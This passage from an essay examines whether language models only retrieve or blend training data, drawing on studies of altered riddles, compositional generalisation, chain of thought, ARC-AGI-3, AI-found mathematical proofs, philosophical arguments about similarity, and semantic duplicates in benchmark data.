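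Those few questions are often close relatives of questions the same model always gets right. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had only one troublesome question, and different models tended to fail the same one. This is hard to explain if the models follow a general procedure that ignores details, but most of the details here are visual. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects, which can make an answer wrong even if the reasoning after it is good. On text-only groups, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure.

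Extended reasoning also helped far more with text than with pictures. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

### How strong is the pull of the familiar answer?

Kelly and colleagues had another model sort the wrong answers by cause. In about 8% of them, the tested model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of using the detail that had changed. That is less than 1% of all answers. Many of the exam's questions have no famous original, so that figure doesn't measure the failure rate on altered puzzles. The results do show that recent models still make this mistake, and that it now accounts for a small share of errors on easy questions.

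A critic can fairly say that a model working only from the content of a question should never make this mistake. The riddles and the car wash example are good evidence that familiar wording and advice affect the answer, sometimes decisively.

Errors on altered riddles are poor evidence that models only retrieve remembered answers. Models without extended reasoning still got half of the altered riddles right, and took them literally much more often than the real ones. Pure retrieval of the original answer can't explain why changing one detail changed the models' responses. Interpolation can, if the representation separates the two versions well enough. So can a learned procedure that a remembered answer sometimes overrides.

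Models also make more mistakes when the misleading cue is stronger. Li and colleagues wrote 19 scenarios, each with a strong, a medium and a weak version of the cue. The right answer stayed the same throughout, but average accuracy across 14 models was 70% with the strong cue, 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one.

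## How models do on problems they have not seen

An altered riddle shares most of its words with the original. A problem with no original should therefore be a harder test for a model that only works near its training data. The test is valid only if we can tell which problems are close to the training data before the model tries them.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, propose a definition of pattern matching that yields such predictions. (A different Chang and colleagues traced facts to training passages.) On this definition, a learner matches patterns when it swaps one part of an input for another that behaved the same way in training. This is closest to interpolation, since the answer depends on several related examples, although the learner substitutes one for another instead of averaging them. It differs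 from retrieval because the learner can answer inputs it has never seen.

### Which new inputs are within reach

Suppose that every input is a list of three symbols, and that training includes these examples:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | 8 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 6 | 9 |

The fragments (1, 2) and (3, 4) lead to the same output when 5 follows them. A learner that treats them as interchangeable can work out the output for (3, 4, 6), which it has never seen. It replaces (3, 4) with (1, 2), finds (1, 2, 6) among its training examples and gives that example's output, 9. The same swap turns (3, 4, 7) into (1, 2, 7), but the learner can't work out the output this way if (1, 2, 7) was not in its training examples.

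Suppose a model has read that soup is lukewarm after half an hour on a table, that it is lukewarm after half an hour on a shelf, and that it has gone off after three days on a table. The model can predict that soup goes off after three days on a shelf by replacing the table with the shelf in the third fact.

Coverage is the set of inputs that one or more such swaps connect to a training example. For example, suppose training also included (7, 9, 6) → 9 and (7, 9, 7) → 2, making (7, 9) interchangeable with (1, 2). The learner could then change (3, 4, 7) to (1, 2, 7), change that to (7, 9, 7), and answer 2.

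The number $k$ measures the strength of the evidence for a swap. Two fragments are equivalent at level $k$ if they share at least $k$ contexts in the training data and their outputs agree in every shared context. In the table, (1, 2) and (3, 4) share only the context 5, so $k = 1$.

### Accuracy inside and outside coverage

Chang and colleagues tested this on small language models they trained from scratch. The main task used 50 symbols and two tables filled in at random. The first table mapped the first two symbols of an input to a hidden intermediate symbol, and the second mapped that intermediate symbol and the input's third symbol to the output. Training used only 70% of the entries in each table.

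Some test questions needed an entry that training had never used, which put them outside coverage. The models got about one in 50 of these right, which is chance, no matter how long they trained. The other questions combined familiar entries in a new way. Accuracy on these rose with $k$, and the models learned the questions with the most evidence much faster than the rest.

With 5,000 training examples, every question of the second kind is already inside coverage at $k = 1$, but the models needed about 20,000 to get nearly all of them right. Arithmetic suggests that requiring more evidence is reasonable. In these random tables, only one pair of fragments in 50 has the same intermediate symbol, and two unrelated fragments still agree in any given context one time in 50. When two fragments agree in the only context they share, the probability that they are equivalent is therefore about 50%.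 If they agree in two contexts, it is 98%.

The models' internal representations followed the same pattern. Fragments with the same intermediate symbol ended up close together, and they were grouped more tightly when training gave more evidence. Training itself produced the kind of representation that defenders of neural networks rely on, but only where the examples supported it.

Larger models didn't escape the need for data. Chang and colleagues proved that a learner restricted to swaps needs roughly $n^c$ examples to master a task with $n$ symbols, where

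$$c = 2.5 - \frac{0.5}{k}$$

The measured exponent was 2.26, almost exactly what the formula gives for $k = 2$, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data required by 4.8. The exponent stayed the same when model size increased from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights.

Chain of thought helped only partly. For a task with three tables, training the models to write down the intermediate symbols lowered the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of symbols required 3.4 times as much data instead of 6 times. In another task, the second symbol of the input affected the output twice, once through the first table and once directly. Fragments such as (1, 2) and (3, 4) are then no longer interchangeable, because the 2 or the 4 matters again later. Without chain of thought, models failed to master this task even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations.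 Writing the intermediate symbol improved their accuracy but didn't make it perfect. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why planning problems are hard for language models, since one fact often affects several steps of a plan, but they didn't test that.

### Why chance outside coverage isn't a general limit

Chang and colleagues deliberately removed every other way of generalising. A random table has no rule to find, so no person or machine could work out a missing entry. The score of one in 50 outside coverage confirms that the experiment had no leaks, but it doesn't show a shortcoming in the models.

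Most real tasks have rules. Chang and colleagues name two other ways a learner might reach a new answer. It might discover a general property of an operation, such as that order doesn't matter when adding two numbers. Or it might notice that the same operation occurs at several points in a problem, and reuse at one point what it learned at another.

Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add on a 113-hour clock, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. Replacing one number in a pair with a different one always changes the sum, so no two numbers are interchangeable and coverage contains only the training pairs. The network still gave the right answer for nearly all of the other 8,900 or so pairs. By Chang's definition it wasn't matching patterns, which agrees with the rule Nanda and colleagues found when they examined its internal workings.

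So this version of the critics' claim can be shown to be false, unlike the version in the GPT-N post, where the meaning of "near" expanded to fit each success. Testing this version on a chatbot is much harder, because someone would have to search trillions of words for fragments that behave alike, and everyday language has no fixed list of fragments.

### New combinations that compute nothing new

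Chang's questions were new inputs to one fixed task. Programmers more often encounter familiar operations in an unfamiliar order. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sequences of simple operations applied to six-letter strings, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels or returning the most common letter. They then tested the models on new sequences of the same operations.

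A new sequence of operations may give the same output as an old one. For example, keeping only the vowels in "banana" gives "aaa", and taking the most common letter of that gives "a". Reversing the two operations also gives "a". For "pepper", the first order gives "e" and the second gives nothing, because the most common letter is "p". The two sequences agree whenever the most common letter is a vowel. Pruthi and colleagues call sequences that produce the same outputs "composition equivalent", whether they agree on all strings or only on some.

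The researchers compared models trained only on final answers ("direct models") with models trained to write the result of each operation. In one experiment the operations were random one-to-one tables, so no two sequences were equivalent. The direct models got none of the new sequences right, while the step-by-step models got nearly all of them. When the researchers added an operation that does nothing, the direct models also became nearly perfect, because many new sequences now differed from sequences seen in training only in the position of that operation.

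With the string operations, the result for direct models depended on how strictly the researchers removed equivalent sequences from training:

| Sequences count as equivalent if they agree on at least | Accuracy when no test sequence had an equivalent in training (%) | Accuracy when all of them did (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of strings | 4 | 70 |
| 50% of strings | 28 | 84 |
| 95% of strings | 84 | 91 |

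Direct models show almost no ability to combine operations in new ways once both the near-exact and the weaker equivalents are removed. With only the near-exact equivalents removed, they score 84%, which on its own would suggest that they have this ability. However, the 1% rule is strict. It treats two sequences as related if they agree on one string in a hundred, so the remaining test sequences are new in a very strong sense.

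Pruthi and colleagues argue that a sequence should count as "unseen" only if it computes something no training sequence computed, not merely if its operations come in a new order. This definition would change how we interpret many results, because a benchmark question can have new wording and a new order of steps but still require a function the model was trained on.

The researchers found signs of the same effect in a real language model, Llama 3 8B, which they trained to predict what short programs output. It improved substantially on a program if training had included other programs that do the same job, and only slightly otherwise. This held even when random strings replaced the function names. The researchers don't claim that the programs' equivalence is the only cause, since real programs differ in many ways that they couldn't control.

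The direct models behave as critics say all models do, but in the experiment with random tables, the step-by-step models solved sequences whose overall function was new. However, they did well on sequences of a new length only when that length was close to those in training, and they did worse when an operation appeared in a position where it had rarely appeared in training.

### When models learn steps they can recombine

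Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, propose that whether training produces reusable steps depends on how far back a model must look to choose its next word. If the last few words are enough, the model can learn each short transition separately and join the transitions in new ways. If the choice depends on the whole preceding text, the model has to recognise that text as a whole, which the paper calls pattern recognition, and few training examples will closely resemble it.

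Short transitions are easier to learn than whole routes because there are far fewer of them. Suppose a problem has ten stages with three possible situations at each, and any situation can lead to any other at the next stage. There are $3^{10}$ = 59,049 routes through the problem, but only 9 × 9 = 81 links between neighbouring stages, and nine well-chosen routes contain every link. Nadgir and colleagues proved that if training routes are random, a learner needs on average at most $E/\epsilon$ of them to see every link in a share $1-\epsilon$ of all routes, where $E$ is the number of links. For 95% of the routes in this example, that is 81/0.05, or 1,620. In their experiments with much larger networks of links, models trained on as few as one route in 100 billion could reproduce more than 95% of all routes.

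They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to solve equations such as $-4(2x + 13) + 10 = -122$. One version wrote the current equation after each operation, so everything needed for the next step was nearby in the text. Another wrote only the operations ("subtract 10 from both sides", "divide both sides by −4"). A third gave the answer without writing any steps.

| What the model wrote | Correct answers (%) |
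|---|---|
| Each operation and the resulting equation | 97.3 |
| Operations only | 58.7 |
| Answer only | 56.4 |

Writing a chain of thought without the intermediate equations hardly helped the model. In 16.6% of its right answers, the written steps were wrong, so its answers evidently didn't depend much on them. The model that wrote each equation never reached a right answer through wrong steps unless the researchers interfered.

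The model that wrote each equation was also more fragile. When Nadgir and colleagues inserted random operations into the models' working with a probability of 30% at each step, it solved 190 problems, while the model that wrote only operations solved 428. A model that relies on its last line will carry a mistake in that line forward. The equation-writing model's accuracy also fell once problems needed more than 12 operations, the maximum in its training data.

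In a second task, which is closer to common sense, the model has to say where someone will look for an object. For example, Nicholas puts a harmonica in a canvas bag and leaves, then Julia moves it to a leather pouch, and the model has to say where Nicholas will look. The test stories had 20 actions and several objects. Models trained to write out, after each event, where everything was and what everyone believed got 86.6% right. Models that wrote nearly as much but only retold the events and the changes each one made got 43.8%, so the length of the working can't explain the gain.

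Nadgir and colleagues also looked for this structure in larger models. They let Qwen3-14B see only the question and its own most recent words while it worked. On school arithmetic, it kept three quarters of its normal accuracy when it could see only its last 70 or so words and word parts, although its solutions usually ran to about a thousand. It got nothing right when those were replaced with the same number taken at random from its earlier working. So the model can reason from a short recent stretch of text, though the experiment doesn't show that it does so when it can see everything.

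In these experiments, each step could be a memorised transition, like the column sums in long addition. A model that "only" retrieves at each step could therefore still be solving new problems by a learned procedure.

### Games that come without instructions

Researchers can control what is new to a small model by training it on artificial tasks, but nobody has that control over the largest models, whose training data is mostly secret. The next best option is to write new problems and keep them hidden. For earlier versions of the ARC tests, Chollet and colleagues reported the best scores only on hidden tasks, to reduce the risk that the tasks had appeared in a model's training data.

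ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games in which the player must work out the controls, rules and goal by trial. The games assume only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and move. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under standard conditions and 100% under conditions adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% under standard conditions, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

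The two sets of conditions differ in what a model can remember. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that in the standard setup a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted setup, it keeps its reasoning from one move to the next, and software condenses long sessions so that it can reuse earlier work. Results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra show how much this matters:

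| Amount of reasoning | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The model solved nearly everything with its memory intact, even at the setting with no extended reasoning, but without that memory it failed more than a third of the test at best. The adapted setup, which preserves memory, gives the model no information about the games, and human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The higher score therefore seems the better measure of whether the model can work out an unfamiliar game.

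Limited memory during play may also explain some of the failures that Chollet attributed to reliance on memorised material. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and condense long sessions. It is a later model than those tested at the launch, so we can't tell how much these settings would have raised their scores.

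GPT-6 Astra didn't need to solve such games by trying everything, as a program could in principle. With the adapted setup, it used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize based the comparison on about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't select for skill at puzzles. In a separate trial where the model could write and run code, it built programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding a path, added rules for combat, then modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

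This is hard to describe as retrieval. The answer to a hidden game is a series of moves that depends on rules the model hasn't read, so a stored series from another game would fail. The model also revised its account of the game as it played, which is more than choosing a familiar label for a familiar scene.

A hidden ARC-AGI-3 game might still combine mechanics found in the public ones or in thousands of commercial games, such as keys that open doors. By Pruthi's standard, a game with new pictures but familiar logic isn't fully unseen. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize notes that they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

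### An operator with no invariant subspace

An open mathematical problem offers a better guarantee than a hidden game that a model has not seen the answer, because specialists have searched for it for decades without finding it. AI systems solved several such problems in late 2026. The invariant subspace problem is a good one to examine because its solution is only five pages long, short enough to identify what was new.

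The problem concerns linear operators, which turn one vector into another and respect addition and scaling. When complex numbers are allowed, every operator on a space with finitely many dimensions keeps at least one line in place. This is true even of a quarter turn of the plane, $(x, y) \to (-y, x)$, which sends $(1, -i)$ to $(i, 1)$. The result is $i$ times the original vector, so it lies on the same complex line. Mathematicians call such a line, or any larger flat set that an operator maps into itself, an invariant subspace.

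The open question was whether every operator on Hilbert space that stretches vectors by at most a fixed factor leaves some closed subspace invariant, other than zero and the whole space. Hilbert space here has infinitely many dimensions, and its vectors are infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. A subspace is closed if it contains the limits of its own sequences. This condition makes the problem hard. Without it, one could take any nonzero vector $v$ and form all finite combinations of $v$, $Tv$, $T^2v$ and so on, where $T$ is the operator. These combinations always form an invariant subspace, and it is never the whole space. A counterexample therefore needs an operator for which these combinations come arbitrarily close to every vector, whatever nonzero $v$ one starts from.

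On 14 November 2026, an internal research version of Claude found such an operator, so the answer is no. Anthropic posted the proof on 2 December, according to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Anthropic researchers checked the argument and helped improve the writing.

Much of the material was familiar. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators with no closed invariant subspaces in the 1980s, but in other infinite-dimensional spaces, whose geometry is less regular. Claude's operator is a limit of simpler ones built from nilpotent blocks. Applying a nilpotent block enough times gives zero, as with the shift $(a, b, c) \to (0, a, b)$. While working on the proof, Claude had also read a construction from an OpenAI result of October, which solved the easier problem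 of finding an operator $T$ without hyperinvariant subspaces. These are subspaces preserved by every operator that commutes with $T$. Two operators commute if the order in which they are applied doesn't matter. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the broad range of AI-produced results that OpenAI released that October.

Claude's new step was to link copies of the same block through small disturbances. OpenAI's October construction separates its blocks with projections that commute with the operator $T$. A projection $P$ keeps part of a vector and sets the rest to zero. If $P$ commutes with $T$, then $T(Pv) = P(Tv)$, so $T$ never moves a vector out of the part that $P$ keeps. That part is an invariant subspace, so OpenAI's construction could not have settled the full problem as it stood.

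A toy version with two copies of a block $A$ illustrates the difference. Kept apart, they act on a pair of vectors as

$$(u, v) \to (Au, Av)$$

The pairs with $v = 0$ form an invariant subspace. It isn't hyperinvariant, because exchanging $u$ and $v$ commutes with this operator and moves those pairs elsewhere. So two separate copies are no obstacle to the easier problem. Now link the copies with a small number $\epsilon$:

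$$(u, v) \to (Au + \epsilon v,\; Av + \epsilon u)$$

This sends $(u, 0)$ to $(Au, \epsilon u)$, so the pairs with $v = 0$ are no longer invariant. The pairs with $u = v$ still are, and in finitely many dimensions some subspace always will be. An operator can get rid of every such subspace only in the infinite limit, and most of the proof shows that this one does.

Anthropic also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) replayed the proof in three separate checkers and confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert space, not the spaces Enflo and Read had dealt with.

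### Retrieval, recombination and new methods

The model can't have retrieved this answer unless everyone had overlooked an earlier solution. If anything, the written record favoured the opposite answer. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that every operator on Hilbert space has an invariant subspace, then withdrew it because of a gap. In 2023 Enflo and Charles Neville separately posted papers with the same conclusion. A model that repeated its training text would have called the problem open or answered yes.

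The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is an unusually direct check on what a model had stored. It concerns maps made of polynomials, such as $(x, y) \to (x + y^2, y)$. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map expands or shrinks space near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. Another polynomial map, $(p, q) \to (p - q^2, q)$, undoes it. Keller conjectured that a polynomial map can always be undone this way when its determinant is a constant other than zero. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude Fable 5 found a map of three-dimensional space that meets this condition and can't be reversed.

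A couple of days later, Cook wrote in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* about asking Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that no counterexample existed and that the problem was still open. So its stored knowledge was wrong about a question that a model from the same company had just helped to settle.

These cases don't rule out recombination. The invariant subspace proof uses nilpotent blocks, limits and an argument by contradiction, all of which mathematicians already knew. Its most original step changes one feature of a construction that the model had read nine days earlier. A critic could fairly call this blending neighbouring methods. But an AI system had also produced the neighbouring method, a month earlier, so the same question applies to that method. The model also had to choose the right change, because many ways of linking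 blocks would leave some subspace invariant, and being close to an existing construction doesn't determine which link will work.

Whether something counts as new also depends on the level at which we look. Lean accepts only steps that follow its fixed rules and a few standard axioms, so at that level every proof, by a person or a machine, recombines known moves. A critic who says that models "only recombine" therefore has to specify larger units, such as whole methods. Chollet did this when he denied that language models can put together a method they haven't learned. The invariant subspace proof counts against a strong form of that claim, because it worked by linking the blocks, a method that the published constructions didn't contain. The proof doesn't settle how large a step models can take.

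The most famous result of the year is less useful here. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof, which has 17 million lines of Lean code, with several checkers within a day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). But Alpöge's attempt at a readable version reportedly ran to more than 250,000 pages (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*). Until someone extracts the main ideas, we can't say how much of the method is new.

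An earlier result on the same function was more plainly built from existing work. In August, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, drawing on decades of research by mathematicians. Much good human mathematics also builds on earlier methods, so using them isn't a sign that a model has failed to reason.

### From proofs to everyday questions

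A model that can solve such problems can still be wrong about what happens to soup on a table, because in mathematics one valid proof is enough, however many attempts fail. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in only one attempt out of a hundred. If it makes 1,000 independent attempts and a program rejects every invalid one, the chance of getting at least one valid proof is over 99.99%. Someone who asks an everyday question usually gets one answer and has no program to check it, so they may discover a mistake only after acting on it, for example by walking to the car wash without their car.

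Checkable answers also make it easier to train models on mathematics, because developers can reward correct answers automatically. Games give similar feedback, since the screen shows at once whether a move worked. It is much harder to write a rule for identifying a sensible answer about a quarrel between neighbours.

Kelly and colleagues' exam of easy questions confirms that the gap still exists. Even GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved all the ARC-AGI-3 games in the adapted setup, couldn't reliably answer every question. However, many of the models' errors came from misreading pictures rather than from a lack of common sense.

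Models don't automatically carry a procedure learned in one form over to another. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) studied questions about the shortest time needed to finish a set of tasks. For example, if potatoes take 20 minutes to boil, onions take 5 minutes to chop and mixing them takes 3 minutes, the dish takes 23 minutes, because the onions can be chopped while the potatoes boil. They wrote the same problems in ordinary language, as computer code and as graphs (points and links, given to the model as lists). Small models trained on code or graphs did well on new problems in the same form but didn't reliably get better at the ordinary-language versions.

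Practice on graphs still helped with worded problems, provided that the model then learned to connect the graphs with kitchens and cooking times. A model with 1.5 billion weights reached 78% on these problems when it trained on graphs and then on ordinary language. It reached 70% after the same amount of training on ordinary language alone, and 43% when the graphs came second. Lin and colleagues left out larger models because these already did reasonably well on such problems without extra training. The gap may be much smaller in the models that prove theorems.

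## Why a match to earlier data is hard to rule out

Whenever a model solves a new problem, a critic can reply that something like it must have been in the training data. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* explained GPT-2's lines about Moloch this way, and someone could say the same about a hidden game or a new proof. Spelled out, the claim is that for every problem $x$ the model solves, there is some training example $x_i$ similar enough to explain the answer:

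$$S(x, x_i) \ge t$$

Here $S$ is a similarity measure and $t$ is the level that counts as "similar enough".

To refute this, someone has to find a solved problem that resembles no training example, which means comparing it with every example. That is possible in principle because the training data is finite. But if the critic hasn't specified $S$ and $t$, they can call almost any example similar once they know the answer was right. And if nobody outside the company can search the data, the critic can always suppose that it contains a match.

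Even a real match wouldn't be enough to explain the model's answer. When Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues traced facts to training passages, the passages most similar to a question often influenced the answer less than other passages did.

### Similar in what respect?

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman criticised loose appeals to resemblance, including the idea that we predict the future by assuming it will be like the past. He accepted that "the future will be in some way like the past", because this is true whatever happens, but it is hard to say in which way.

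Goodman illustrated this with points on a graph. If the points so far lie on a straight line, the next one might continue the line, but wherever it falls, some curve passes through it and all the earlier points. The same is true of the four points used earlier, (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). They lie on $y = x^2$, which gives 100 at $x = 10$. They also lie on

$$y = x^2 - \frac{x(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)}{90}$$

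which gives 44. Replacing the 90 with other numbers gives other answers. So a model could answer anything at all, and its answer would still fit a pattern in the data.

One might try to avoid this by counting shared properties, so that two things are more alike the more properties they have in common. This fails too. Take four texts: the question about soup on a table (Q), a complaint about coffee going cold on a desk (C), a soup recipe (R) and a train timetable (T). A property divides the texts into those that have it and those that don't. Each text can be on either side, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible properties, including one that no text has. For two given texts to share a property, both must have it, while the other two texts can each have it or not. That leaves $2 \times 2 = 4$ shared properties for any pair:

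| Pair | Groups of texts that have each shared property |
|---|---|
| Question and coffee complaint | QC, QCR, QCT, QCRT |
| Question and recipe | QR, QCR, QRT, QCRT |
| Question and timetable | QT, QCT, QRT, QCRT |

By this count, the timetable and the complaint about cold coffee are equally similar to the soup question. With $n$ objects, any two share $2^{n-2}$ properties. Satosi Watanabe derived this result in 1969, and it is known as the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

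Someone has to decide which properties matter before similarity means anything, even if nobody cares about a property such as "is either the soup question or the timetable". Goodman pointed out that the decision varies with the purpose. At an airport, a spectator may group suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight and the passengers by destination. If one glass holds water, a second hydrochloric acid and a third water with a drop of red dye, the first two look more alike, but a thirsty person needs to group the first with the third.

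Once someone names the property that two things share, calling them "similar" adds nothing, since two things that are similar in being red are just both red. Suppose a critic says that the soup question resembles the complaint about coffee because in both cases nothing is heating the liquid. If the model responds to that property, it has picked out the fact from which "colder" follows. The critic has then described something very close to a learned procedure, even if they call it resemblance.

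None of this counts against a claim that specifies its measure. The distances between the six recorded falls in the earlier example were definite numbers, and so is the cosine of two vectors. Goodman accepted that laboratory measurements could define a standard of similarity for the conditions in which they were made. But a critic can't choose the measure after seeing the answers. That rules out using the tested model's own representation without further argument, because a network that does well has usually learned, as both sides expect, to put new cases near old ones with the same answer.

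### A table of every answer

A critic could avoid the problem of similarity by claiming that the model has stored the exact answer to everything it gets right. The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine in 1981. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* recounts, a large and clever team spends a very long time writing a sensible reply to anything a judge might type, and the machine just looks up the replies. It behaves exactly like an intelligent adult, but nobody would call it intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block used the example to defend psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

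Behaviour alone can't rule out Block's machine, because one can write a table containing any list of right answers, however long. We can rule it out by its size instead. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a table covering every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words needs $10{,}000^{100} = 10^{400}$ entries, while the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

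A much smaller table wouldn't fit inside a language model either. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. There are $10^{16}$ possible four-word inputs, so a table covering all of them wouldn't fit even if each entry took up a single bit. Most of those inputs are nonsense, but the earlier estimate of $10^{20}$ sensible twenty-word sentences still comes to about six million for every bit in the model.

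So a model that handles most of what people type can't be a complete table. It could still be a small table plus some way of handling inputs that aren't in it, which is closer to what most critics have in mind. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, so it lacks 13 × 12. A one-nearest-neighbour method would copy the answer to 12 × 12, which is 144. Adding another 12 gives the correct answer, 156, but that takes a procedure as well as a lookup. The argument from size shows that a model must do more than look up whole answers, but not whether it blends stored answers or calculates new ones.

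### Duplicates that filters miss

The other way to protect the claim is to rely on data that outsiders can't search. This doesn't work for Olmo 3, one of the few capable models whose developers published the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched that data for semantic duplicates, which are training items that are worded differently from a test item but whose solution is enough to solve it. One test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The training data contained a function that does this, with different code and its own description of the task.

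For each test item, the researchers picked the closest training texts by cosine similarity between representations from a separate model. Another language model then judged whether each text was a duplicate of the item. On 190 pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, it wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. They found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a collection of competition programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of simpler ones.

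Developers try to remove test items from their training data, but their filters mostly look for shared strings of text. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicate pairs for CodeForces, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all of them together removed 0.6%. A developer's statement that it has removed the test items is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the same problems in different words.

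This is good evidence for the critics, with two reservations. Spiesberger and colleagues also count a training text as a duplicate if it poses a more general problem or supplies the key insight. By that standard, a textbook explanation of an algorithm could be a duplicate of every problem the algorithm solves. A student who had read the textbook would have very few unseen problems left, although we would normally say the student had learned a method. Cosine similarity was an unreliable way to find the duplicates. The closest training text was a duplicate for only 28% of CodeForces problems, and the researchers had to search the 100 closest texts to find a duplicate for 76%.

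To find out whether duplicates raise scores, they then split each test in half, gave Olmo 3 extra training on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. MuSR, in the table below, consists of long murder mysteries in which the model has to choose between two suspects.

| Extra training | MuSR: half with duplicates (%) | MuSR: held-out half (%) | MBPP: half with duplicates (%) | MBPP: held-out half (%) |
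|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | – | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Similar texts that aren't duplicates | – | 68.6 | – | 48.8 |

On MuSR, Olmo 3 improved just as much on mysteries for which it had seen no duplicate. Retrieval can't explain that, because there was no stored answer. The model must have learned something that the mysteries have in common, such as how motive and opportunity point to the murderer. It might be a procedure that works only on these mysteries, and Spiesberger and colleagues call such gains "shallow generalization". Their evidence that the generalization is shallow is weaker. The MuSR training didn't help on another set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 scored only a little above chance on those anyway. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the score on a different programming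 test from 55% to 67%, but semantic duplicates didn't help at all on a set of logic puzzles.

Training on texts that were merely similar made almost no difference to MuSR or MBPP, and it lowered the score on the logic puzzles from 37% to 23%. In these experiments, a question's resemblance to the training data, as measured by cosine, wasn't enough to explain a right answer. MuSR is a weak test of this, though, because even the closest texts had a cosine of only about 0.4.

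To see whether a realistic amount of duplication matters, the researchers trained three models on 10,000 examples, of which 500 were semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries. That gave each mystery four duplicates, which matches their estimate of how often duplicates of an MBPP task occur naturally. Accuracy on the held-out mysteries was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after the same training without duplicates. (For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.)

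The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the training data they searched, but they could search only 1% of the pretraining text, along with all the data from later stages. If a duplicate occurred 100 times in the pretraining text, a random 1% sample would still miss every copy 37% of the time. Olmo 3 scored 66% on MuSR without any extra training, where guessing gives 50%. That may be a modest success on problems with new content, but the search can't rule out that duplicates contributed to the score. Even with open data, failing to find a match is weak evidence that a problem is new unless the search is thorough.

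### Erdős problems that someone had already solved

Even in mathematics, where the published literature is open to everyone, it is hard to tell whether a solution is new. Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand of them as "open" or "solved".

In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had made progress on problems from this list, including 10 "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as eWeek reports in *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted the post.

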